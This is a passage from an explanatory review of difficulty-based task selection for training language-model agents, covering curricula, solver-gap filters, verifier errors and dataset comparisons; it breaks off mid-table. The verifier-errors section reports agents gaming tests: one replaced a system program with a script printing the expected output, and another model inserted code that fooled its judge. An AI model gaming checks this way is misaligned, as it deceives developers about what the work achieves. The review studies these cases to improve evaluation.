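5. It updates the regrets and priorities. New levels enter the buffer, and when the buffer is full each one displaces the level with the lowest priority.

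A mutation can make a level easier or harder. If the new level is too easy or too hard for the learner, its regret will be low and the program will rarely choose it. The program will replay levels with high regret and mutate them further, so the buffer can shift towards harder levels as the learner improves.

### Results and ablations

Faro and colleagues compared Frontier Learning with several baselines. Three used only the 8 starting levels. One of these drew levels at random, PLR favoured levels with high regret, and SEC favoured levels with large advantages. A fourth baseline, domain randomisation, drew new levels at every step without recording which had been useful. The table gives accuracy on settings the learner had not seen, averaged over four runs.

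| Puzzle | Learner | Steps | Frontier Learning | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Qwen3-4B-Base | 200 | 50.9% | 44.7% (domain randomisation) |
| Countdown | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 200 | 39.2% | 33.8% (domain randomisation) |
| Sokoban | Qwen3-4B | 200 | 45.2% | 41.1% (PLR) |
| Decimal arithmetic | Qwen3-4B-Base | 200 | 34.7% | 31.0% (domain randomisation) |
| Dice | Qwen3-4B-Base | 500 | 71.8% | 33.3% (SEC) |
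| Largest island | Olmo3-7B-Instruct | 500 | 73.7% | 52.0% (PLR) |

The gains after 200 steps are modest, and for decimal arithmetic the spread between runs is about as large as the gain. The differences are much larger in the longer runs. In the dice puzzle, the learner calculates the exact probability of an outcome when rolling several dice. The standard baselines stopped improving after 100 to 200 steps, while Frontier Learning kept improving until the end. It reached 72.6% with four dice and 20.7% with five, where no standard baseline exceeded 5.5%. A version of dynamic sampling with the same total number of attempts scored 25.4%.

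Part of this gap comes from how little the fixed baselines had to work with, since 8 levels can't cover every difficulty. But a wider range of levels was not enough by itself, because domain randomisation had one and scored only 23.4% on the dice puzzle. Faro and colleagues also ran versions of their method with parts removed or simplified:

| Version, on the dice puzzle | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exploration, levels drawn at random | 30.8% |
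| Exploration, levels drawn by regret | 33.5% |
| Exploration and simple mutation, levels drawn at random | 36.9% |
| Simple mutation, levels drawn at random | 47.1% |
| Mutation, levels drawn by regret | 62.5% |
| Full method | 71.8% |

Simple mutation is equally likely for every level. Most of the gain came from changing levels that were already useful, and regret helped identify them. Random exploration added about 9 points to the regret-guided version but seems to have hurt the version that drew levels at random, although that version's results varied widely between runs.

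The full method took 27.8 hours, compared with 18.7 for PLR, because harder puzzles led to longer answers. It had already reached 68.0% after 18.7 hours, so the extra time doesn't explain its lead. All the tests used new settings of the puzzle the learner had practised, so the results provide little evidence about reasoning in general.

### Two scores that place the frontier differently

Regret and p(1 − p) are both zero for uniform groups, but they rank mixed groups differently. For any group with at least one success, regret is 1 − s/n, so it is highest when exactly one attempt succeeds. The table gives both scores for 8 attempts, with p estimated as s/8.

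| Successes in 8 attempts | Regret | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 6 | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

A task with a very low pass rate usually produces no success at all, so its average regret is low. The expected regret of a task with pass rate p is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − p.

Expected regret is highest at a pass rate of about 26% with 8 attempts and about 17% with 16. With 8 attempts, a task with a pass rate of 10% has nearly the same expected regret as one with 50% (0.47 and 0.50), but its p(1 − p) is only about a third as high. Selecting tasks by regret therefore directs training towards harder tasks than selecting by p(1 − p) does, especially when each task gets more attempts.

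The evidence doesn't clearly favour either score. SEC's score treats high and low pass rates symmetrically, as p(1 − p) does, while PLR used regret on the same fixed levels. Each had the higher average in three of the six experiments. Regret carries a risk because it gives the highest score to problems with only one success, and that success might be a lucky guess. Averaging over many problems from a level reduces this risk, but a developer with a fixed list of separate tasks can't do that.

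### Regret between two trained agents

In decision theory, regret is the shortfall from the best result one could have achieved. Researchers brought the idea into task generation through unsupervised environment design, in which the training environment changes along with the agent. An early method is PAIRED (Dennis et al., 2020), in which two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, train in environments that a third model generates. PAIRED measures regret as the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, and the generator's reward grows with this gap. The generator gets no reward for an impossible environment, because both agents fail.

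This resembles the gap between a weak and a strong solver, but the solvers in pipelines like that of Chen and colleagues don't learn. A task that DeepSeek-R1 fails and DeepSeek-V3.1 completes will still meet the rule after the learner has mastered it. In PAIRED, the protagonist is the learner, so when it catches up with the antagonist on one kind of environment, the gap closes and the generator has to find another kind. The antagonist improves too, so the range of environments that count as solvable can grow during training.

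Frontier Learning replaces the antagonist with the learner's own best attempt, counting a problem as solvable if the learner solves it at least once in 8 attempts. This avoids training a second agent, but the method cannot distinguish a problem that only a stronger model could solve from an impossible one. It can reach harder levels only when the learner occasionally succeeds on them. Whether such training gives a model new abilities is a separate question.

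### Extra attempts, stale estimates and exhausted pools

Measuring the learner's pass rate during training can require many more samples. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for Chinese school mathematics, reports that dynamic sampling generated up to 3 to 9 times more samples per batch. Many of the extra samples were usable but didn't fit in the batch, so the developers tried saving them for the next one. Yu and colleagues found that dynamic sampling hardly changed total training time, because a few very long answers take up most of the generation time and the model needs fewer training steps.

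Foster and colleagues' figures also suggest that the extra attempts can shorten training overall. In one of their set-ups, selection raised the time for generating answers from 20 to 80 seconds per step, while the update took 200 seconds. Each step therefore took 27% longer, but with 2.5 times fewer steps the learner would reach the same accuracy in about half the time.

The balance may be worse for agents. These experiments used mathematics problems and puzzles, where an attempt is a single written answer. An attempt at a command-line task can take much longer, and CalibForge allows up to 30 minutes for each one. Eight attempts at a task that is too hard could use up to four hours of machine time without improving the model. Screening tasks first with fixed solvers may therefore be worthwhile, even if it is less accurate.

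Reusing old results takes less compute, but they go out of date. Zhou and colleagues found that even two sets of fresh attempts by the same model gave failure rates that differed by about 0.17 on average. The existing estimation methods they tested were off by more than 0.25, and the errors began to grow after about 40 training steps. Foster and colleagues found severe overfitting when they only occasionally refreshed their list of learnable questions.

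A fixed pool also runs out of useful tasks. As the learner approached 95% accuracy on the GSM8K training questions, Foster and colleagues had to double the number of candidates to keep finding learnable ones. Procedural generators avoid this problem for puzzles by adjusting simple settings, but research questions and software repairs have no such settings. A language model has to write new tasks of those kinds, and in some systems that model is the learner itself.

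## How far difficulty labels can be trusted

All of these methods turn a few passes and failures into a difficulty label. The label can be wrong because the solver was lucky or unlucky, the task was broken, or the verifier misjudged an attempt. Even an accurate label may apply only to the solver whose attempts were used to compute it.

### Too few attempts

A solver with a 30% pass rate fails a single attempt 70% of the time and three in a row 34% of the time. Even one with a 63% pass rate would fail three in a row 5% of the time.

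Choosing tasks because a solver failed them also makes them look harder than they are. Suppose the weak solver's pass rates on a pool of tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If a developer selected the tasks the solver failed on one attempt and ran it on them again, the solver would pass about 33% of them without having learned anything. If the developer selected only tasks the solver failed on three out of three attempts, it would still pass about 20%. Anyone who measures a learner's progress on tasks that the learner failed has to subtract this effect.

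Comparing two solvers adds a second source of luck. If two equally able solvers each pass a task half the time and each tries it once, there is a 25% chance that the one labeled strong will pass and the one labeled weak will fail, so the task will falsely appear to separate them. If the strong solver gets three attempts, as in the pipeline of Chen and colleagues, the chance rises to 44%.

A false gap of this kind may do little harm, because a task that both solvers pass half the time is still useful for training. Easy tasks are a bigger problem. If both solvers pass a task 90% of the time, a single probe shows a false gap only 9% of the time, but machine-written pools contain many such tasks.

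More attempts would help, but they can take a long time. To measure a pass rate of 50% to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 96 attempts. At CalibForge's limit of 30 minutes per attempt, that could take 48 hours of machine time for one solver on one task.

### Repeated probing

CalibForge tests both solvers again after each revision, which would produce many acceptances even if the revisions had no effect. On the first probe, 19% of candidates showed the target result. If every candidate had the same 19% chance on every probe, the share that had shown it at least once would be

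1 − 0.81⁵ ≈ 65% within five probes

1 − 0.81²⁰ ≈ 98.5% within twenty probes.

*CalibForge* reports 54% and 93%, so luck alone could have produced a faster rise than the one observed. This calculation is not in the paper and uses only its published percentages.

Candidates are unlikely to have identical chances, and a small change to that assumption brings the two curves close together. If 8% of candidates always showed the target result and the other 92% showed it 12% of the time, the shares would be 19% on the first probe, 51% within five and 93% within twenty, again assuming that revisions don't help. A candidate would have a 12% chance if the strong solver always passed it and the weak solver passed it 88% of the time, so most of the accepted tasks would be ones that the weak solver nearly always completes.

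This does not show that revision failed. Removing a worked example from an instruction, as the authoring agent did in one published case, very plausibly makes a task harder. But the acceptance curve can't separate the effect of such changes from the effect of trying again. Running both solvers several more times on the accepted tasks could separate them, as could probing a batch of candidates repeatedly without revising them.

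To keep costs down, *CalibForge* gives each solver only one attempt at a task. It acknowledges that the result may change on another attempt and that success rates from several attempts could be more reliable. Evidence that revising tasks helps therefore has to come from how well models perform after training on the revised tasks.

### How filtering concentrates broken tasks

This example uses invented numbers to show how strongly a filter that keeps failures favours tasks with wrong answer keys. Of 1,000 candidate tasks, 100 have wrong keys. The weak solver matches the key on 70% of the sound tasks and 2% of the broken ones. The strong solver attempts only the tasks the weak solver failed, and matches the key on 60% of the remaining sound tasks and 3% of the remaining broken ones.

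| Stage | Sound tasks | Broken tasks | Broken share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Weak solver fails once | 270 | 98 | 27% |
| Strong solver succeeds in one attempt | 162 | 3 | 2% |
| Strong solver succeeds in at least one of three | 253 | 9 | 3% |

The weak solver's filter nearly triples the share of broken tasks. One attempt by the strong solver removes almost all of them but also discards 108 sound tasks, which are probably among the hardest in the pool. With three attempts, the pipeline discards 17 sound tasks and lets through about 9 broken ones.

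The last row assumes that every attempt at a sound task has the same 60% chance of success. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so extra attempts help less than the row shows. For example, the model that Chen and colleagues trained solved 40.7% of held-out tasks within eight attempts, but it would have solved about 86% if every attempt had the same chance of success.

Giving the weak solver extra attempts raises the share of broken tasks in the pool. If the weak solver had a 70% pass rate on every sound task and had to fail three times, only 24 sound tasks would survive alongside 94 broken ones. This rule would remove more of the easy tasks, but almost 80% of the tasks left for the strong solver would be broken.

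The strong solver's check works because the solver is unlikely to match a wrong key by accident. It works much less well if the solver makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the key. If the solver matched 30% of the wrong keys in the example instead of 3%, about 29 broken tasks would pass in one attempt and make up 15% of the accepted set. In imitation learning, these tasks do more harm than unsolved ones because each comes with a trajectory whose reasoning leads to a wrong answer.

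Chen and colleagues' method carries this risk because DeepSeek-R1, which writes the questions, and DeepSeek-V3.1, the strong solver, come from the same developer. DeepSeek-R1 is also the weak solver, so if it repeats an error it made when writing a question, that question goes into the pre-training material with the wrong answer.

Using a solver from another developer should help, but models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

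### An audit of accepted tasks

Chen and colleagues had graduate students with relevant expertise inspect a random sample of 200 accepted tasks. A task passed if its question was well posed, non-trivial and at postgraduate level, and the agent's solution was factually correct and logically sound. Over 96.5% passed.

At most 7 of the 200 tasks therefore failed. Seven failures are consistent with a true failure rate of about 1.7% to 7%, or roughly 200 to 850 faulty examples in a training set of 12,000. This is a good result for machine-written questions. The reviewers found defects more often among the tasks that the strong solver never completed, so the filter seems to remove broken tasks.

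The audit may still have missed some errors. Reviewers assessed a finished solution that agreed with the key, and a fluent solution can persuade readers who would have reached a different answer on their own. Expert reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam also approved many questions that later turned out to have wrong answers.

The audit also tested only whether the tasks were sound. Testing the difficulty label would have required running DeepSeek-R1 on the sample again to see how often it still failed.

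### Verifier errors

An easy task can look hard if the verifier rejects the weak solver's correct answer, and an unsolved task can look solvable if it accepts the strong solver's wrong answer. Extra attempts make a wrong acceptance more likely. A verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers, with independent errors, will accept at least one of three wrong attempts 14% of the time.

Gupta and Joshi found that programs that compare an answer with a key err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while language models acting as judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones. On MATH-500, a program that applied fixed rules rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judging the same problems accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

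Difficulty labels can depend as much on the answer-checking software as on the solver's ability. In one audit in the survey, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of a set of answers that were all mathematically equivalent to the key. A model could therefore appear to fail a task because of how it wrote a fraction.

These errors may be most common on hard tasks, which developers most want to label correctly. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that had no answer key and rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Verifiers with a key may do better, but if they show the same pattern, a low measured pass rate on a hard task will partly reflect the verifier's mistakes.

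An agent can sometimes pass the tests for programming and command-line tasks without doing the work. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to find such shortcuts in 1,860 tasks from five collections, without showing them the tests. The models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%), 238 of which came from SETA, a machine-generated collection meant for training.

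One SETA task asks for a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. The tests check this by running a standard program that lists the available resolutions. An agent passed by replacing that program with a script that prints the three expected lines.

The models had instructions to cheat, so the rate should be lower in ordinary attempts. Still, a pass on such a task doesn't show that the strong solver did the work, and a solver gap may appear because the strong solver found a shortcut and the weak one didn't. *CalibForge* describes auditing successful runs on its final benchmarks for this kind of cheating, but the filters it lists for training trajectories cover the test result, length, invalid tool calls and certain special tokens.

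A few such trajectories can affect a learner. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which six models first imitated a set of trajectories, 1.2% of which contained cheating. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps and their real performance collapsed, while the other four cheated little or not at all.

When developers measure difficulty by the learner's own pass rate, the learner can also distort the measurement. *Gaia2* (2026), which describes a set of simulated tasks for agents, reports that a model in training learned to insert increasingly complex code into its answers to search tasks, which caused the judging model to accept wrong answers. A program that selected tasks by pass rate would have treated these tasks as ones the learner was mastering. Adding a check on the style of the answers fixed the problem.

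### Whether difficulty belongs to the task or the solver

The methods described so far treat difficulty as relative to a solver. *GRADS* argues that the ordering of tasks by difficulty is a property of the data. Its pipeline builds a graph of the facts and inferences needed to answer a question and measures difficulty by depth, the length of the longest chain of necessary steps. Questions with a depth of up to 3 are easy, 4 or 5 medium, and 8 or more hard.

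Three models of very different ability attempted questions about software issues, particle physics and computer security. The table gives their average scores over the three subjects, with each answer scored against a list of required claims.

| Solver | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.9% | 61.4% | 48.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.6% | 32.7% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23.1% | 14.7% | 10.8% |

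The order of the three sets was the same for every model in every subject. But Opus 4.8 did better on the hard questions than Sonnet 4 did on the easy ones. A developer who wanted questions on which the model scores about 50% would choose the hard set for Opus 4.8 and the easy set for Sonnet 4. All three sets would be too hard for Qwen3.5-4B. One group of questions can therefore be harder than another for models with very different capability frontiers.

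Item response theory, a method from educational testing, expresses this in a formula. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes its most widely used version, which gives each solver an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. The chance that the solver passes the task is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A solver whose ability equals a task's difficulty passes that task half the time. Suppose a strong solver has an ability of 1 and a weak solver −1. The table shows how they would do on four tasks, and how often a single probe of both would show a solver gap.

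| Task difficulty b | Strong solver passes | Weak solver passes | Probe shows a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95% | 73% | 26% |
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 53% |
| 2 | 27% | 5% | 26% |
| 4 | 5% | 1% | 5% |

The tasks have the same order of difficulty for both solvers, but the difficulty at which each solver passes half the time differs by two units. The filter favours tasks midway between the two solvers' abilities, but it is imprecise, because a task that the weak solver usually passes is still half as likely to be accepted as one at the midpoint.

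The formula assumes that the tasks have the same order of difficulty for every solver, which is only approximately true. CalibForge's password-manager task, which the weaker model passed and the stronger one failed, is an exception, although faulty tests caused that result. The evidence in *GRADS* is much stronger for groups of questions than for single ones. Depth correlates with score at −0.45 and accounts for only about 20% to 30% of the variation in scores. *GRADS* advises treating the difficulty of any single question as approximate and notes that the remaining variation differs between solvers.

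Some features of the experiment also made a clear ordering easier to obtain. Opus 4.8's scores come from only 20 questions per subject and level. If the other models attempted the same questions, as seems likely, an unusually hard sample would have lowered all three models' scores together. The pipeline also left a gap in depth between medium and hard questions, which makes scores on the two levels more likely to differ. Even with this gap, Qwen3.5-4B scored almost the same on medium and hard security questions, at 12.6% and 12.0%.

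Even so, measured depth was a better guide than the difficulty a task's author intended. *GRADS* includes results for TaskCraft and WebShaper, two earlier systems that expand questions to make them harder. Opus 4.8 scored 80% on TaskCraft's easy physics questions and 95% on its hard ones. On WebShaper's physics questions, it scored 93.8% on the easy set and 100% on the hard set.

### Ratings from people and predictions from models

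A developer could avoid running solvers by asking people how hard each task is. Several well-known test sets have such ratings, including MATH, whose problems have five levels of difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that these ratings are costly to collect and mainly reflect what people find hard.

Human difficulty ratings are only loosely related to what models find hard. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of mathematics problems by applying item response theory to the answers of 35 models. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.34, and it fell to 0.28 when only Qwen models were used. People tend to rate a problem by how much reasoning it needs, but a model may solve a hard problem because it saw a similar solution in training, or make a mistake in a long but routine calculation.

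*RIDE* uses item response theory instead of a simple error rate because the error rate gives every model's answer equal weight. But both measures had similar correlations with the human ratings. This is expected, since the one-parameter version above ranks tasks in the same order as the error rate when every solver attempts every task. Item response theory is more useful when solvers have attempted different tasks, because it can account for each solver's ability.

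It also needs many solvers. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies the theory to models that grade students' answers, treating the models as solvers and the answers as tasks. In a test against known values, the method's estimates had a correlation above 0.99 for grader ability but about 0.90 for answer difficulty. A pipeline with two solvers and one attempt each has far less information about any task.

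Asking a language model to predict difficulty takes even fewer resources. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) describes a test of ten models on questions from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, whose difficulty had already been estimated with item response theory. The models' predictions were useful for ranking the questions but systematically wrong in absolute terms, and they changed with the wording of the prompt.

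These predictions can help sort a batch of tasks by difficulty, as in the VADE pipeline, which keeps the tasks a model ranks hardest. They are much less suitable for choosing tasks that a learner passes about half the time, because the pass rate depends on the learner's ability as well as the tasks' relative difficulty. To find those tasks, a developer still has to run the learner on at least a sample from each difficulty level.

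## Whether frontier-targeted data trains better agents

Difficulty labels that are often wrong about individual tasks can still be useful if the tasks selected with them collectively train a better agent. To find out, developers have to train the same learner on selected and unselected data and compare the results. Chen and colleagues ran such a test on research questions, and *CalibForge* reports one on command-line tasks. Selection helped in both tests, but researchers outside these projects have found weaker effects, and in some cases none.

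### Gap selection against random selection

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen3 models twice, once on 12,000 trajectories that had passed their solver-gap filter and once on 12,000 drawn at random from the same pool of hardened questions. The table gives percentage scores on four tests, all taken with tools. The ZPD Exam includes the geogrid question, R-Bench has 1,093 graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and xBench-ScienceQA has 100 science questions in Chinese.

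| Learner | Training data | Humanity's Last Exam | ZPD Exam | R-Bench | xBench-ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 5.9 | 35.2 | 58.2 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random selection | 16.9 | 85.1 | 66.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gap selection | 18.8 | 86.8 | 67.2 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 8.4 | 48.6 | 65.1 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Random selection | 20.9 | 88.0 | 69.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Gap selection | 23.8 | 90.9 | 70.3 | 51.0 |
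| Qwen3-30B | None | 10.2 | 47.2 | 55.1 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Random selection | 20.9 | 89.1 | 72.2 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Gap selection | 25.7 | 91.4 | 74.4 | 54.0 |

Gap selection did better in all twelve comparisons, but some of the differences are tiny. Its lead with Qwen3-32B on R-Bench is 0.8 points, or nine questions, and its largest lead on xBench-ScienceQA is ten questions. Its lead with Qwen3-30B on Humanity's Last Exam is 4.8 points, or about 100 of 2,154 questions, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

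Most of the improvement came without the filter. On Humanity's Last Exam, random selection alone raised Qwen3-30B's score from 10.2% to 20.9%, which is 69% of its total gain. That share was 81% for Qwen3-32B and 85% for Qwen3-8B.

How to interpret the remainder depends on whether Chen and colleagues screened the random set for correct answers, which they don't report. Every trajectory in the selected set ends in a correct answer.

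If the random trajectories did not have to end in a correct answer, most would be wrong, because DeepSeek-V3.1, the strong solver and teacher, solved only 29.5% of a sample of candidates on its first attempt. The two sets would differ much less in difficulty for the weak solver, because DeepSeek-R1 had probably failed almost every question once during the rewriting. The filter would then help mainly by removing failed attempts, most of them at sound questions. Reviewers examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3.1 had failed three times and blamed a faulty question or answer key in 10.5% of cases and poor execution of a sound plan in 71%.

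Suppose they did screen the random set. If DeepSeek-R1 can answer about 17% of the pool on a fresh attempt, as the two published yields suggest, then every 1,000 candidates contain about 170 easy questions and 331 that pass the filter. The strong solver would complete most of the easy ones too, so about two thirds of a screened random set would be tasks the filter also accepts. Replacing the other third with harder tasks would then have raised the score by up to 4.8 points, which would be strong evidence for selecting by difficulty. The published numbers fit both accounts, and only a test using a random set known to contain correct answers could distinguish them.

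Questions that the filter rejected as too easy were also useful. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B continued pre-training on 50 billion tokens of condensed documents and knowledge questions before fine-tuning it on the selected trajectories. This raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam from 25.7% to 28.6%. The continued pre-training used far more data than the fine-tuning, so the gain doesn't show that an easy question is as useful as a hard one.

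### Comparison with three existing datasets

Chen and colleagues also compared their data with three other datasets: TaskCraft, a machine-generated set of tool-use tasks; MegaScience, which draws mainly on university textbooks; and MiroVerse, a mixture that includes multi-step search and scientific reasoning. This time they kept only correct answers from every dataset and trained on 25,600 rounds from each. Given the average lengths they report, 25,600 rounds is about 7,700 of their own trajectories or 11,700 of MiroVerse's, which are shorter.

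The next table gives the scores on Humanity's Last Exam, with the random selection from the earlier experiment added.

| Training data | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaskCraft | 14.6% | 18.4% | 19.9% |
| MegaScience | 14.2% | 18.5% | 20.2% |
| MiroVerse | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Random selection from the pool | 16.9% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| Gap selection from the pool | 18.8% | 23.8% | 25.7% |

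Even the random selection beat all three existing datasets, so part of the lead comes from the questions rather than the filter. The question pool accounts for half of the 3.8-point lead over the best existing dataset for Qwen3-8B, but only 0.7 of the 5.5 points for Qwen3-30B. The pool may resemble Humanity's Last Exam more closely than the existing datasets do, since both the pool and the exam consist largely of postgraduate questions with short answers.

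The advantage disappears on the ZPD Exam. TaskCraft scored slightly higher than gap selection with two of the three learners, although the exam comes from the same pipeline as the selected data. Training on any of the four datasets brought every learner above 84%.

### CalibForge's four versions

The best evidence that CalibForge's revisions work is a training experiment. The system built four sets of 1,300 tasks from the same starting clues:

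- In the first, the authoring agent checked its own tasks and received no feedback from other solvers.
- In the second, a separate copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted each task. The authoring agent saw the result and decided for itself whether to revise.
- In the third, the agent revised under the multi-solver rule.
- In the fourth, it revised under the contrastive rule.

The teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then attempted each task twice, and the developers trained an Instruct version of Qwen3-30B on the attempts that passed. They tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 hand-written command-line tasks. The margins are standard errors over three runs.

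| Version | Trajectories | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | none | 7.87% ± 0.00 |
| No solver feedback | 2,466 | 17.60% ± 0.99 |
| One solver, no target | 2,493 | 23.97% ± 1.98 |
| Multi-solver rule | 2,425 | 29.21% ± 1.12 |
| Contrastive rule | 2,561 | 30.71% ± 2.28 |

The amount of data can't explain these differences, because the multi-solver version came second with the fewest trajectories. The contrastive rule beat no feedback by 13.1 points, about five times the standard error of that difference. It beat the single solver by 6.7 points, or about six tasks, which is only a little over twice the standard error. The two rules are too close to rank. These standard errors cover only repeated testing of the trained models, not the variation from training each version again, which *CalibForge* does not report.

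The trajectory counts suggest why calibration helps. With two attempts at each of 1,300 tasks, a version could produce at most 2,600 trajectories, and every version produced at least 93% of that. The teacher therefore passed nearly all the tasks, even those written without solver feedback, so impossible tasks can't be the main reason for the weaker results. It is more likely that the tasks were too easy or the tests too lenient.

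The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, though, because an authoring agent with an acceptance rule has to keep revising, while one without a rule can stop at any time. Some of the published revisions clarified an instruction or corrected a test, which could improve the training data even if the difficulty stayed the same. A fairer control would give the single-solver version as many rounds of revision as the other two.

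### The reinforcement-learning comparison

*CalibForge* also reports training Qwen3.5-35B by GRPO on three sets of 1,024 tasks. One set came from the two calibrated collections, one from the version without solver feedback, and one from the single-solver version. The model attempted each task 16 times per step, and the developers tested each checkpoint five times. Training on the calibrated tasks generally gave the highest scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 over the first 280 steps, and the lead was clearer towards the end.

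This comparison removes the teacher, so the calibrated tasks' advantage can't come from giving the learner better solutions to imitate. But the developers didn't use dynamic sampling, so any uncalibrated tasks that the learner solved every time took up places in the batch and taught it nothing. The advantage may come partly from wasting fewer attempts, which a developer could also achieve with dynamic sampling during training.

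### Transfer to software engineering

The full collection of 5,431 tasks also did well against five published collections of command-line tasks. The developers had the same teacher solve the tasks in every collection and trained the learners in the same way. One of the five comes from *Endless Terminals* (2026), whose pipeline generates tasks without calibrating them to a solver. Another comes from *SETA* (2026), whose pipeline has a stage that adjusts difficulty, although the comparison used an early release of 1,375 tasks. Besides Terminal-Bench 2.1, the comparison covers SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 long repair tasks in existing software projects, and Doc2Repo, in which the agent writes a whole project from a description.

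| Learner | Training data | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Pro | Doc2Repo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | None | 7.9% | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | Endless Terminals | 18.7% | 21.3% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | CLI-Gym | 22.9% | 28.3% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | SETA | 22.9% | 26.4% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | TerminalTraj | 24.7% | 25.7% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | TermiGen | 27.7% | 26.8% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | CalibForge | 31.8% | 29.4% | 36.0% |
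| Qwen3.5-35B | None | 35.6% | 41.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | TermiGen | 38.2% | 43.4% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | TerminalTraj | 39.7% | 43.9% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | CalibForge | 47.6% | 44.3% | 48.8% |

CalibForge's lead on Terminal-Bench didn't come from the size of its collection. A model trained on only the contrastive set of 1,300 tasks scored 30.7%, and quadrupling the number of tasks added about one point. A model trained on the 1,300 tasks written without solver feedback scored 17.6%, below all five rivals.

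CalibForge's lead was much smaller on the other two benchmarks. With Qwen3.5-35B, it beat the best rival by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench but by only 0.41 points on SWE-bench Pro, or three tasks out of 731, in a single run. On Doc2Repo, its lead was under two points for both learners, which is within the margin of error. Skills learned from all the collections carried over to software engineering, and calibration added little.

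### Thirteen datasets under one recipe

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B separately on each of thirteen datasets, including CalibForge, Endless Terminals and their own Tmax-13K. Each run took 500 steps and used a variant of GRPO with 32 attempts per task. To measure difficulty, they had Gemini 3 Flash attempt 250 tasks from each of six datasets, eight times per task. The table shows selected results. Terminal-Bench Lite is a companion benchmark on which small models score higher. Standard errors are between 1 and 2 points.

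| Training data | Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.4% | 20.5% |
| TerminalTraj | 54% | 52.5% | 15.9% |
| TermiGen | 57% | 54.7% | 21.2% |
| CLI-Gym | 41% | 61.6% | 24.6% |
| CalibForge | not measured | 59.9% | 26.5% |
| SWE-Smith | 54% | 60.2% | 27.3% |
| Endless Terminals | 92% | 62.0% | 28.4% |
| Tmax-13K | 49% | 65.6% | 29.6% |

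Agents trained on CalibForge scored slightly lower on both benchmarks than agents trained on Endless Terminals, with differences well within the error. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, agents trained on SETA's tasks scored 26.5%, the same as with CalibForge, and agents trained on the very hard tasks that Li and colleagues built by extending solutions over many rounds scored 27.3%. Across the six datasets with a measured pass rate, difficulty had no clear relation to results. Agents trained on the hardest dataset, CLI-Gym, scored lower than those trained on the easiest.

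This nearly reverses the ranking in *CalibForge*, where Endless Terminals came last of the six collections and TermiGen second. The learners were different, but the training method probably matters more. In imitation, the learner copies routine solutions to easy tasks, and nothing in the procedure filters those tasks out. Ivison and colleagues used dynamic sampling, which picked out the useful tasks during training, so Endless Terminals did well despite being an easy dataset. This took considerable computing time, because filling one batch from Endless Terminals needed up to seven times the minimum number of attempts.

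How easy a task is also depends on the model attempting it. *Endless Terminals* reports that Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.7% of the pipeline's held-out tasks before reinforcement learning and 53.3% afterwards. A collection on which Gemini 3 Flash passes 92% of attempts can therefore be close to a small model's frontier.

Ivison and colleagues varied difficulty by asking the authoring model for tasks ranging from a few commands to workflows of 30 to 60 commands. Unlike in a solver-gap pipeline, no solver checked the resulting tasks. In about 40% of groups during training, every attempt failed. Training on their dataset still gave the highest average on both benchmarks, although its lead over Endless Terminals on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was only 1.2 points.

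### When stricter filtering lowered scores

A solver-gap filter discards every task that the strong solver can't complete. Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested a similar condition by itself in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*. They had a teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.2, attempt a large set of machine-written command-line tasks, then trained Qwen3-8B on different subsets of the trajectories and tested the trained models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the previous version of the benchmark.

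| Trajectories kept | Number | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
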